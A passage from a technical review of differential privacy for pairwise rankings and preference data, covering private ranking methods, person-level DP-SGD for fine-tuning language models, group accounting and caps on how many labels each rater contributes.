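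The published accuracy theorems require ε to exceed a constant divided by √log n, so they may not apply to budgets this small. Xia and Gu (2026), in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, extend the comparison-level result to smaller budgets when each item has enough comparisons. They choose the penalty using only the privacy budget.

### Ranking by noisy win counts

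An analyst who needs only the order of the items does not need the Bradley-Terry model. Cai and colleagues' other method counts each item's wins, adds Laplace noise and ranks the noisy counts. The goal is to rank items by their average probability of beating another item. The method finds the top k items if this probability differs enough between the items ranked k and k + 1, and the required gap is of the same order as the error bounds above.

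Reversing one comparison moves a win from one item to another, changing the win counts by a total of 2, so comparison-level privacy requires noise of scale 2/ε. Rater-level privacy requires 2L/ε, because changing one rater's answers can change the counts by a total of 2L. Cai and colleagues specify L/ε, on the grounds that each count can change by at most L, but this guarantees only 2ε rather than the ε they state. Doubling their noise corrects this without affecting the rates.

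With the corrected noise, the scale is 2L/ε and each item has about 2mL/n comparisons. As a share of an item's comparisons, the noise is

n/(mε),

which again does not depend on L. For the twenty language models, this is 100% at ε = 0.1 per rater, compared with 2% at ε = 0.01 per comparison. If two models' win rates differ by ten percentage points, the rater-level noise puts them in the wrong order about 47% of the time, and the comparison-level noise about 1%. To bring the rater-level figure down to 1%, the analyst would need 10,000 raters at ε = 0.1, or 1,000 at ε = 1. These numbers are the same whether each rater supplies five labels or 500, although sampling error adds to them when labels are few.

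If every pair has the same number of comparisons, both methods rank items by noisy win counts. The left side of the estimator's equation is then, up to a constant, the same increasing function of the score for every item, so ranking the private scores gives exactly the order of Nᵢ − wᵢ. The estimator uses more noise, with scale 8/ε instead of 2/ε at the comparison level and 8L/ε instead of 2L/ε at the rater level.

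### Experiments with five to fifteen labels per person

Cai and colleagues' rater-level simulations used five labels per rater. One set varied the number of items with 1,000 raters, and another varied the number of raters from 250 to 2,000 with sixteen items. The comparison-level simulations used ε between 0.5 and 2.5 and, at their largest, 300 or more items. Counting generally recovered the top quarter of items better than the estimator, and both clearly beat an earlier private method for selecting top items. Errors at ε = 2.5 were much closer to those without privacy than to those at ε = 1.

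In the simulations that compared every pair exactly once, the two methods differ only in their noise, apart from ties and numerical error, so counting's advantage there is not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model.

The real data came from two student surveys. In one, 303 students each compared all fifteen pairs of six European universities. In the other, 98 students made up to six comparisons among four extreme statements about immigrants. Neither survey has a true ranking, so Cai and colleagues measured how much the private ranks differed from the non-private ones and found that they were close.

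At ε = 1, the formula n/(mε) gives noise of 2% for the universities and 4% for the statements. With so few items to rank, at most a few hundred people were enough. Neither survey tests raters with hundreds of labels or a privacy budget as small as 0.1.

Even comparison-level noise can add substantial uncertainty. In simulations by Xia and Gu with 500 items and about 200 comparisons per item, standard 95% confidence intervals for a score contained the true value only 72% of the time at ε = 1. Correcting for the penalty and the noise raised coverage to 96%, but the intervals were 2.3 times as wide as without privacy.

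Xia and Gu also ranked 99 language models on a creative-writing task, using an AI judge in place of human raters. With 80% of pairs sampled, their test ruled DeepSeek-V3.1 out of the top ten in every run without privacy, but in only 60% of runs at ε = 1. For a rater with five labels, ε = 1 per label amounts to ε = 5. They leave rater-level privacy to future work, which would have to account for dependence among one person's judgments.

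### Raters who disagree or lie

Cai and colleagues' accuracy results assume that all raters share the same preference probabilities and that every answer is an independent draw from them. The privacy guarantee does not need these assumptions. They define neighbouring datasets using replacement answers drawn from the shared preferences, but their proof holds for any replacement answers, including deliberate lies.

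If raters have different tastes, one person's answers are correlated and carry less information than the same number of answers from different people. In the example, each rater judges a given model about fifty times. If those judgments have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to 50/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8.5, independent judgments under the standard survey formula. The model's 10,000 comparisons are then equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones, and the sampling error is 2.4 times the theoretical value.

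Disagreement among raters also affects what the ranking means. Suppose 60% of raters rank A above B above C, while 40% rank B above C above A. B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so both methods aim to put B first, even though most raters prefer A to B. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of privately combining people's whole rankings into the one that best represents them. It doesn't assume that raters share preferences, but each rater has to supply a complete ranking.

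The rater-level method also assumes that everyone supplies the same known number of labels. If one rater gives 500 and everyone else gives five, protecting that rater takes a hundred times as much noise as protecting any of the others.

How far dishonest raters can shift the ranking depends on who chooses the pairs. Suppose models A and B would otherwise tie, and ten of the 200 raters work together to make A beat B. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the ten can vote for A and against B whenever either appears, which opens a gap of about 500 wins, or five percentage points. If raters choose their own pairs, each of the ten can compare A with B 500 times, which opens a gap of 5,000 wins, ten times as large as under random assignment.

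Privacy noise makes the result of such an attack less certain, but it doesn't reduce the average shift in the counts. If the pool grows and the bloc remains 5% of it, the five-point shift stays the same while the noise becomes relatively smaller.

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, study colluding voters who know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm. Datar and colleagues show that Rank Centrality, a popular method that is optimal when everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, performs poorly even if a small constant fraction of voters are malicious. Their own algorithm produces a reliable ranking as long as honest voters outnumber malicious ones, and they prove that no algorithm can do so dependably when honest voters are a minority.

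## Fine-tuning a language model with each person as the privacy unit

An analyst who ranks a fixed list of items can add noise once, but private fine-tuning adjusts thousands or millions of weights and adds noise at each of many steps. Researchers have two ways to make this noise protect everything one person contributed. In 2024 experiments, the two performed about equally well, and both were far less accurate than training without noise. The loss depends heavily on how many people supplied the data, which is a problem for preference datasets with dozens or hundreds of raters.

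### Clipping, averaging and adding noise

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, takes a random batch of records, computes a gradient for each, averages the gradients and moves the weights accordingly. It repeats this thousands of times. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the private version. At each step it includes every record in the batch independently with probability q, then clips each record's gradient g to a maximum length C:

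g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

Gradients shorter than C stay as they are, while longer ones keep their direction and shrink to length C. The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, divides by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

One record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise is proportional to C, so C cancels out of the privacy calculation. For a given δ, ε depends only on the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps T. C still affects accuracy, because a small C distorts more gradients and a large C adds more noise.

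The privacy guarantee applies to the unit whose gradient the algorithm clips. If it clips each comparison's gradient to norm C, a rater with 500 comparisons in the batch can shift the gradient sum by up to 500C.

### Two routes to protecting a person

Chua and colleagues compared two ways of extending DP-SGD to protect each person rather than each record. Before training, the capped method keeps at most k records from each person and discards the rest. It then runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to protect any group of k records.

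Person-wise DP-SGD changes the training loop instead. Each step samples people, draws some records from each of them, and averages each person's gradients. It then clips each average to length at most C, sums the clipped averages, and adds noise. One person can shift the sum by at most C, however many of their records are used, so the privacy calculation is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD with people in place of records. The method comes from federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without uploading their data.

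If a rater has 500 labels and k is 10, the capped method uses the same ten labels throughout training and leaves the other 490 unused. Person-wise DP-SGD makes a fresh draw of ten labels each time it samples the rater, so over a long run it can use all 500.

### Why the general group bound fails for DP-SGD

The capped method requires calculating how much privacy k records have together. For DP-SGD, the general group bound is far too pessimistic. Ganesh (2024) identifies two reasons in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*.

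The general bound uses only one pair of values, ε and δ, for a single record, although DP-SGD satisfies a whole curve of such pairs.

The bound also requires the developer to compute ε for one record at an extremely small δ. Ganesh uses a simplified form of the bound, which multiplies δ by k·e^(kε). To promise ε = 30 at δ = 10⁻⁶ to a person with ten records, the developer must show that ε = 3 for one record at a δ of about 10⁻²⁰. Software often handles numbers this small poorly. For 2,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

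Ganesh's analysis uses the fact that a person's records rarely fall in the same batch. Each of the k records enters a batch independently with probability q, so the number in a batch follows a binomial distribution. With k = 10 and q = 1%, a batch contains none of the person's records 90.4% of the time, one record 9.1% of the time, and two or more 0.4% of the time. The chance that all ten appear together is 10⁻²⁰.

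Once everything is divided by C, the attacker at each step has to decide whether a draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or from one centred on X, the random binomial count. Both distributions have standard deviation σ. Ganesh proves that no step of DP-SGD reveals more than this test would. An accounting program can then combine the T steps numerically at the δ the developer wants, without going through a much smaller δ.

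Under this analysis, ε grows almost in proportion to k, even at values around 50, where the general bound grows exponentially. The computed privacy loss is also exact in the worst case, when all of a person's gradients point the same way and the attacker sees the model after every step. Publishing only the final model might reveal less, but Ganesh conjectures that the difference is small or zero for losses like those of neural networks.

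The random batch size also matters because, with a fixed size, adding one person's record to a batch removes someone else's, and the sum can shift by 2C instead of C. Ganesh finds that doubling the noise gives nearly the same ε as before when the dataset is much larger than the batch and the batch is much larger than k.

The tighter analysis helps less when there are few raters. In the running example of 200 raters with 500 labels each, a batch of 1,000 labels contains five from each rater on average, and less than 1% of batches contain none from a given rater. Capping each rater at ten labels doesn't change that average if the batch size stays at 1,000, since each batch then contains half of the 2,000 remaining labels. To lower it, the developer would have to use smaller batches, in which the noise is larger relative to the sum of the gradients.

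### Emails and book summaries

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 125 million weights, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used two datasets. The Enron email collection has 240,173 training records from roughly 18,000 senders, and BookSum has 9,600 training records of book summaries. BookSum doesn't name authors, so they treated each book as a "person". An average of 52.2 records per book implies about 184 books, close to the size of a rater pool.

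The Enron counts overstate how much some people wrote. An email copied to several recipients became several records with the same text, so long recipient lists explain part of the gap between the median sender's two records and the maximum of 5,049.

The results are in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely next tokens. The last row comes from separate runs with ten records per person and no noise:

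| ε | Enron, capped | Enron, person-wise | BookSum, capped | BookSum, person-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| No noise | 19.53 | 18.64 | 25.62 | 24.12 |

Person-wise DP-SGD had lower perplexity in seven of the eight private comparisons, but never by more than 0.2. On Enron at ε = 1, choosing the better method lowered perplexity by 0.14, while removing the noise would have lowered it by almost 15.

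Even the ranking of the methods is uncertain. In another of Chua and colleagues' comparisons, the capped method reached 28.23 on Enron at ε = 8 by using each sender's ten longest emails, which is lower than either figure in the table. Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that their implementation may have hurt the capped method's results, because it repeated emails to reach k when a sender had fewer. The median sender had two emails, so this repetition affected most senders when k was five or ten.

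A larger privacy budget helped the email model much more than the book model. With person-wise training, raising ε from 0.5 to 8 lowered perplexity by 6.8 on Enron but only by 0.4 on BookSum. Removing the noise lowered BookSum perplexity by another 2.9. The datasets differ in many ways, but this pattern would be expected if BookSum's 184 people are too few to outweigh the noise even at ε = 8.

### How many records per person

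More records per person give the model more varied data. In the capped method they also require more noise, while in person-wise DP-SGD they don't. The effect on Enron was less tidy than this suggests:

| Records per sender | Capped, ε = 1 | Capped, ε = 8 | Person-wise, ε = 1 | Person-wise, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.67 | 30.13 | 34.37 | 30.12 |
| 5 | 34.26 | 28.74 | 35.02 | 30.29 |
| 10 | 35.23 | 28.51 | 34.01 | 29.87 |

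The capped method performed best with five records at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8, as one would expect if a looser privacy budget allows more records. Without noise, perplexity fell steadily from 23.00 to 19.53 as k rose.

Chua and colleagues write that person-wise DP-SGD improves steadily with k, but on Enron, five records did worse than two at both privacy budgets. On BookSum at ε = 1, perplexity fell from 27.62 with two records to 27.35 with twenty, with most of the drop between two and five. Differences this small may be due to chance or tuning.

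The choice of records mattered about as much as the choice of method. On Enron, the capped method did best when the developer selected the longest emails. Person-wise training generally did best when it joined all of a person's text and drew random passages from it. This approach has no obvious equivalent for preference comparisons. Person-wise training was also less sensitive to the clipping length, probably because averaged gradients vary less than single ones. On one graphics processor, both methods took only 4% to 9% longer per step than ordinary training.

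### Hundreds of thousands of people

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compared the same two methods at a much larger scale in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on 135.8 million Stack Overflow posts by 342,477 users, and on 708,241 CC-News articles from 8,759 websites, counting each website as a user. They removed near-duplicates of both datasets from the pre-training text, because a model that had already seen the data would have less to gain from private training.

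Both methods had the same number of gradient computations per step, from 1,024 to 16,384 in the main results, to keep the comparison fair. On Stack Overflow, person-wise DP-SGD did at least as well as the capped method in every setting, and its lead was largest when ε was small and the computing budget was large. On CC-News, it did better in many settings but not all. Both methods always did better than the model without fine-tuning, even under strict privacy.

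Two of the researchers later published a plain-language account, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), that agrees with the paper about computation but contradicts it about privacy. The paper reports that the advantage on CC-News was greatest with large computing budgets or small ε, meaning stronger privacy. Ganesh and Charles write that the capped method could perform better on that dataset when the developer wanted more privacy or used little computation.

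Person-wise averaging helps more when a person's gradients point in different directions. Suppose that each of a person's k gradients has length L. Their average has length L if they all point the same way, but only L/√k if they are at right angles to each other. In the second case, the developer can choose a smaller clipping threshold C without losing any signal and add proportionally less noise. In Charles and colleagues' simulations, person-wise DP-SGD gained most from extra records when each person's data varied widely.

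Charles and colleagues conjecture that the capped method never needs more noise than person-wise training when all of a person's gradients agree, and they prove a weaker version of this. Person-wise sampling includes a person's full contribution in a batch or none of it. The capped method spreads the person's records across many batches, a few at a time, and these frequent small contributions weaken privacy less than occasional large ones.

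In preference data, a rater who always chooses the longer answer might produce similar gradients, while one who judges poems, recipes and computer code on their merits might produce varied ones. Averaging each person's gradients would then reduce the noise more for the second rater. Neither 2024 paper tested this on preference comparisons.

### Rules for setting the group size

For the capped method, Charles and colleagues recommend setting k to the median number of records per person. Their best values were about 128 on Stack Overflow, where the median was 183, and 16 on CC-News, which equalled the median. Similar values worked across privacy and computing budgets. With this rule, the developer doesn't have to train many models to find k, and a private algorithm can estimate the median with little overhead.

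In person-wise training, the developer has a fixed number of gradients and must trade off the number of people per step against the number of records per person. The recommended procedure starts with small values of both. It estimates whether doubling the people or the records per person would reduce the noise more, makes that change, and repeats until the computing budget runs out.

On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the best approach was to increase the number of people per step to 512 before using more than one record from each. Earlier federated experiments had used 1,000 people with 256 records each, but 4,096 people with 64 records each gave a lower loss for about the same computation.

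A developer with 200 raters can include at most 200 people per step, not 512. Once every step includes all of them, the developer can use more computation only to process more labels from each rater or train for longer.

The doubling procedure also estimates the typical length of people's average gradients from the private data without adding noise, and the reported ε doesn't include the resulting privacy loss. Charles and colleagues note that tuning the clipping length on the data is common but not private, and they leave the problem open.

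The reported values of ε need two further corrections. For CC-News, the main privacy calculation assumed ten times as many websites as the dataset contained, so the real dataset would have a weaker guarantee. Both teams calculated ε as if they had sampled each batch at random, but they shuffled the data and worked through it in order, which can give less privacy. Charles and colleagues warn against using this shortcut to report guarantees on sensitive data. The shortcut affects both methods, so the comparison between them is still informative.

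### Larger models since 2024

Private training has since moved to larger models, but the privacy unit is not always the person. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training favours those that pass the check.

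Zhao and colleagues treat each problem, with its G solutions, as the privacy unit. They combine the gradients of all the solutions to a problem and clip the result once to norm C, so one problem can shift the gradient sum by at most C. Clipping each solution's gradient separately would allow a shift of up to GC. Person-wise DP-SGD likewise combines the gradients of all the records sampled from one person and clips the result once.

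At ε = 8, private training kept 85% of the improvement that ordinary training achieved on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It kept only 45% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Reducing ε to 1 lowered the MATH score by at most 1.2 percentage points.

These results don't apply directly to people who contribute several problems. At ε = 8, the general group bound multiplies δ by about nine million for someone with three problems, which makes the guarantee meaningless for any δ above roughly 10⁻⁷. Ganesh's accounting would give a usable figure, because the method is a form of DP-SGD with random sampling. Even so, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a person is harder to protect the more problems they supply.

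Guides to private training increasingly tell developers to account for people who contribute many examples. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), which helps developers choose model and batch sizes for a given privacy budget, warns that real applications may need a user-level guarantee. *How to DP-fy Your Data* includes limiting each user's contribution as a step in preparing a dataset.

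### A few hundred raters

Both methods apply to preference data with little change. The developer replaces the loss for predicting text with the loss for predicting a rater's choice, and each comparison still produces one gradient. The main difference is the number of people. Stack Overflow's training split had more than 1,500 times as many users as MultiPref has annotators.

To simplify the noise calculation, suppose that all N raters take part in each of T steps of person-wise DP-SGD. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, the total privacy loss is μ = √T/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier, so a given μ requires σ = √T/μ. After averaging over N raters, each step adds noise with standard deviation C√T/(μN) to every weight's gradient.

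Independent noise accumulates in proportion to √T, so after T steps its standard deviation for each weight is CT/(μN), times the learning rate. For d trained weights, the total noise has a typical length √d times as large. The signal, meanwhile, can move the model by at most CT times the learning rate, and only if every rater's gradient has length C and all of them always point the same way. The ratio of noise to the largest possible signal is therefore

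√d / (μN).

Neither the number of steps nor the number of labels per rater appears in it. At δ = 0.00001, ε = 1 corresponds to a μ of about 0.267, which gives these ratios:

| Raters | 1,000 trained weights | 1 million trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 75 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 18,000 | 0.007 | 0.2 |
| 342,477 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

Learning is still possible when the ratio is above 1, because much of the noise can fall in directions that barely affect the model's answers. But the table suggests that a developer with 200 raters should train few weights, for example only the last layer of a reward model. With 50 raters and ε = 1, even the last layer may have too many weights.

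Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024), in *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, criticise earlier algorithms with proven guarantees because they need a number of users that grows polynomially with the number of weights. Chua and colleagues tested one method designed to add less noise, but it requires different people's gradients to be far more similar than they were in the experiments.

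Charles and colleagues' experiments give some guidance on which method suits a small pool. They recalculated the noise for CC-News as if it had 7,417, 74,170 or 741,700 users. The capped method gained more from extra users, while person-wise training gained more from extra computation. A developer who can't recruit more raters but can use more computation therefore has reason to prefer person-wise training, although the smallest case in these experiments still had more than thirty times as many people as the running example.

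Recruiting more raters also helps more than asking each one for more labels. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Lévy et al., 2021) shows that, for several learning problems, the error that privacy adds falls like 1/n with the number of people and like 1/√m with the number of samples each supplies. Doubling the number of raters halves this error, while the original raters would each have to supply four times as many labels to halve it. If a developer can afford 100,000 labels, collecting 250 from each of 400 raters instead of 500 from each of 200 reduces the added error by about 29%.

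These rates apply to a developer who holds the true labels. *Rate optimality and phase transition for user-level local differential privacy* (Berrett, 2025) shows that when people randomise their data before handing it over, the error can't in general be made to vanish for a fixed number of people, however much data each holds. The same limitation applies to flipped preference labels.

Guarding against strategic raters takes stronger privacy protection than the published values of ε suggest, because both 2024 papers define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a person. A rater who misreports can reverse their clipped average, which shifts the sum by 2C instead of C. If every rater takes part in every step, this doubles μ. At δ = 0.00001, an ε of 1 for leaving then becomes about 2.1 for misreporting. For a bloc of ten, μ is ten times as large, so ε is about 14 if the members leave and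 about 36 if they misreport.

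## Choosing how many labels to use from each rater

A developer who protects everything a rater supplied must decide how many labels to accept from each person. The noise must hide the largest contribution allowed, so a high cap adds noise to the whole result. A low cap discards labels and changes whose judgments the model learns. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019) analysed this tradeoff in *Bounding User Contributions* and found that, for a private sum, the best cap leaves about 1/ε people above it.

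### The best cap for a private sum

Suppose rater i supplies xᵢ labels and an analyst wants to publish the total. With a cap of c, the analyst adds up min(xᵢ, c) over all raters and then adds Laplace noise. One rater can change the capped sum by at most c, so rater-level privacy requires noise of scale c/ε, which is also the noise's average size. Adding the labels that the cap discards gives an upper bound on the average error:

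c/ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − c).

Raising the cap by one label adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one label from each rater above the cap. This reduces the error bound as long as more than 1/ε raters are above the cap. The best cap is therefore the 1/ε-th largest contribution, with 1/ε rounded up to a whole number, and it does not depend on how far the heaviest raters exceed it. The true average error is somewhat below the bound, because noise sometimes offsets the missing labels, but it is always at least half the bound.

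Suppose the 200 raters in the running example contribute unevenly, with the rater ranked r supplying about 17,000/r of the 100,000 labels. The top-ranked rater then supplies about 17,000 labels and the lowest-ranked about 85. Amin and colleagues call such power laws extremely common in real datasets.

| Cap | Raters at or above it | Labels discarded | Error bound, ε = 1 | Error bound, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
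| 17,000 | 1 | 0 | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| 8,500 | 2 | 8,500 | 17,000 | 93,600 |
| 1,700 | 10 | 32,800 | 34,500 | 49,800 |
| 170 | 100 | 71,200 | 71,400 | 72,900 |

At ε = 1, any cap between 8,500 and 17,000 labels per rater gives the lowest bound. At ε = 0.1, the best cap is about 1,700, which is how many labels the tenth most prolific rater supplied.

When 1/ε is a whole number, the lowest error bound equals the total number of labels from the 1/ε heaviest raters. In this pool, that is 17% of all labels at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 0.1. If the same number of raters supplied the same total evenly, at 500 labels each, the bounds would be 500 and 5,000 labels. The uneven pool's bounds are 34 times and ten times as large, respectively.

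The table also shows why a fixed percentile is a poor rule for sums. The 95th percentile of this pool is about 1,700, which is the right cap for ε = 0.1 but doubles the bound at ε = 1. Amin and colleagues found the same pattern when they privately estimated the number of ratings in MovieLens, which contains 20 million film ratings by 138,000 people. Caps at the median and the 95th percentile each did well at only one value of ε, while a cap that depended on ε did at least as well at almost every value.

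The best cap can be different when estimating averages. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) derives the preprocessing strategy with the smallest worst-case error over all datasets. In its experiments, this strategy also had a much lower average error than Amin and colleagues' strategy, even when all samples came from the same distribution.

### When heavy raters differ from the rest

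Discarding labels harms a trained model less if other people's labels contain the same information. Amin and colleagues split the model's excess error into sampling error, privacy noise and bias. Suppose a cap of c labels per person reduces the total from n to m. In their example setting, the privacy part grows with the square of c/(εm), where c/m is the largest share of the remaining labels that one person can hold. The bias depends on the fraction of labels kept, m/n, and on how much the model's loss varies between people. If everyone's data come from the same distribution, there is no bias at any cap.

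In the skewed pool, a cap of 1,700 leaves 67,200 labels. If all raters judge alike, the only drawback is that the sampling error rises by about 22%. A low cap may then be worthwhile, even though it would make a sum badly inaccurate. This helps explain why Charles and colleagues found the median a good cap for fine-tuning, while Amin and colleagues found it a poor one for counting.

Now suppose that the ten heaviest raters are programmers who choose the shorter answer 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. The programmers supply half the labels, so 65% of the uncapped labels favour the shorter answer. A cap of 1,700 labels per rater reduces the programmers' share of the labels to a quarter, and 58% of labels then favour the shorter answer. With a cap of 170, 52% do.

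Whether this change is an error depends on what the developer wants to learn. Amin and colleagues measure bias against the original mix of labels, in which a person with 17,000 labels counts a hundred times as much as someone with 170. If the developer wants each rater to count equally, the target is 51.5%, and the cap brings the data closer to it.

Ignoring differences in skill is harder to justify. If the ten raters who supply the most labels are right 90% of the time and the others 70%, a cap of 1,700 labels per rater lowers the labels' average accuracy from 80% to 75%. *How to DP-fy Your Data* also warns that people with more data may have better data.

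A cap can also remove most of the data on a particular language or task. If the third-heaviest rater, with 5,700 labels, is the only one who judges answers in Welsh, a cap of 1,700 discards 70% of the Welsh labels. The developer could give the remaining labels more weight, but restoring the Welsh labels' original share would also restore the rater's original influence, which would require more noise.

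Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't remove the problem. If the cap stays fixed while everyone keeps labeling, every rater eventually reaches it and the data approach an equal mix of raters, whatever the original proportions were. If the cap rises in proportion to the dataset, one person's possible share stays constant, and so does the error from privacy noise. Amin and colleagues suspect that some error of this kind is unavoidable, but they leave the question open. In their simulations at ε = 1, the best cap affected only two to eight people, and the combined bound on bias and noise remained well above zero.

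Their bounds are more useful for explaining this tradeoff than for choosing a cap. For a cap of 1,700 in the skewed pool, the general bound allows a bias of up to 0.45 on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1, and the main theorem counts this term twice. A developer would learn more by training on public data with several caps and comparing the results.

### Dropping, redrawing or down-weighting labels

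The easiest way to cap each rater's labels is to drop the surplus before training, as the capped fine-tuning method does. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that this works with established software for private training, which generally protects single examples.

The guide's simplest recipe for a cap of b is to run a comparison-level method with ε/b and δ/b. By the group bound derived earlier, this gives the intended ε, but the actual δ can exceed the intended one by a factor of up to (e^ε − 1)/ε. This factor is about 1.7 at ε = 1 and about 370 at ε = 8. A developer can correct for this by starting with a smaller δ, or avoid it by using the tighter accounting for DP-SGD.

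The choice of which labels to keep also matters. Amin and colleagues keep each person's first c examples. With raters, this would favour labels made before they had much practice, which a random draw avoids. The developer can also select labels by their content, provided that the selection for each rater depends only on that rater's data. Keeping the labels on which a rater disagreed with the majority would break the privacy calculation, because one rater's answers could change which of the other raters' labels are used in training.

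Person-wise DP-SGD draws labels afresh at each step, and drawing more labels per rater does not require more noise. But the training software has to track which rater supplied each label, and according to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, none of the well-known private training libraries offers this method yet.

A third option keeps all the labels but gives each of rater i's labels a weight of min(1, c/xᵢ). With a cap of 1,700, each label from a rater with 17,000 counts as a tenth of a label. The rater's total weight is at most c, so a private weighted sum needs the same noise as one computed after dropping labels. Each rater has the same share of the result as they would after dropping labels, so the bias is the same on average. The result is more precise because it uses all 17,000 of that rater's labels instead of a sample of 1,700.

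When down-weighting labels in model training, the developer has to clip each gradient before applying the weight, so that the rater's combined influence stays within the limit. The privacy calculation also has to use the rater's total weight directly, because ordinary group accounting counts records and would treat this rater as a group of 17,000.

### Setting the cap without leaking data

The formula for the best cap uses the raters' actual contributions, which are private data. Suppose the analyst sets the cap to the tenth-largest contribution in the skewed pool. If the heaviest rater then withdraws, the eleventh-heaviest moves up to tenth place and the cap falls from about 1,701 to 1,547. The lower cap also reduces the capped contributions of the nine other heavy raters.

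As a result, one person's withdrawal lowers the capped total by about 3,090, or 1.8 times the change that the noise was supposed to hide. If the eleventh rater had supplied almost no labels, the total would fall by nearly ten times the cap. The amount of noise also changes with the cap, which gives an observer another clue.

Amin and colleagues therefore require the analyst to privately compute any statistic used to set the cap, and they point to existing algorithms for private percentiles. These algorithms use part of the privacy budget, which is a serious drawback in a small pool. If the analyst uses half of a budget of ε = 0.1 to check how many raters exceed one proposed cap, the check needs noise of scale 20, but the analyst is looking for a cap that only about ten raters exceed. In a dataset the size of Stack Overflow's, this much noise would barely affect an estimate of the median.

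A developer with 200 raters would usually do better to choose the cap using earlier projects or public data. Whoever assigns the work can also limit each rater's labels in advance, which avoids paying for labels that a later cap would discard. Both limits apply to accounts, so a person with several accounts can exceed them.

### Comparisons that belong to two people

Under label privacy, a comparison belongs only to the rater. If the developer also wants to protect the text, the comparison also belongs to the person who wrote the prompt. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) study this kind of training data, in which one example may contain private information about several people.

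Ganesh and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if they have the same record of who owns each example and differ only in the content of examples that involve one person. A prompt writer's examples are the comparisons based on their prompts, and a rater's are the comparisons they judged. This definition protects what people wrote and chose, but not how many comparisons they took part in or with whom. A stronger definition would also count datasets as neighbours if they differ by the removal of one person and all their examples, but Ganesh and colleagues know of no practical way to train language models under it.

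When each example belongs to both the rater and the prompt's writer, person-wise DP-SGD can't simply average each person's gradients and clip the result. If one rater has judged prompts by 300 writers, changing that rater's data changes the average gradients of all 300 writers as well as the rater's own, so clipping each average no longer limits one person's total influence to a single clipped gradient. Ganesh and colleagues instead select a subset of the examples in which nobody owns more than k, then train privately on that subset using group-privacy accounting.

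The cap applies to both owners of a comparison, the rater and the prompt writer, so the smaller group can determine how much data is kept. Suppose the 200 raters judge 500 comparisons each, and the prompts come from 50 writers who each own 2,000 comparisons. A cap of 500 would keep all 100,000 comparisons if only raters counted as owners, but applying it to writers as well leaves at most 25,000.

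Finding the largest permitted subset is computationally hard in general, and Ganesh and colleagues prove that it is hard even when no example has more than three owners. If each comparison has exactly one writer and one rater, however, this is a matching problem that standard algorithms solve efficiently.

A proposed greedy method for the general case sorts examples by their number of owners, fewest first. It then goes through the list once, keeping each example if none of its owners has already reached the cap.

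One test of the method used the abstracts of 1.9 million scientific papers and treated each paper's authors as its owners. With a cap of three, the method selected 475,831 abstracts from the training set of about 1.7 million, which was 98.7% of the maximum possible under that cap. The cap itself therefore caused most of the loss of data. An optimal selection would have improved the model's test loss by no more than about 0.25%.

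The method favours papers with few authors. Ganesh and colleagues got a noticeably better model when they ignored the cap and trained on a random subset of the same size with the same noise. Compared with that subset, the greedy selection reduced accuracy by about as much as dividing ε by at least 1.4. They tried to correct the imbalance by including more papers with many authors, but that made the dataset smaller and the relative noise larger. For the abstracts, keeping as many examples as possible worked best at every ε they tested, from 4 to 64, but in a synthetic classification task, a compromise between size and balance did better.

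Letting the method reuse examples from people below the cap gave a similar result. Reuse helped at every setting with the abstracts, but in the synthetic task only when ε was below about 1 or 2, depending on how unevenly people contributed. Sorting preference comparisons by number of owners would make no difference, since each has two, the prompt writer and the rater. The selection could still favour people whose partners are far from the cap.

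The greedy method has to process examples one at a time, which is slow for very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that runs in parallel. In each round, the algorithm nominates examples for every person below the cap, up to that person's remaining allowance. It keeps only examples nominated for all their owners. By default, everyone's examples follow the same random order, so owners don't choose which ones it keeps. The short paper doesn't measure how much data the method keeps or how well models trained on that data perform.

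### What a cap does without noise

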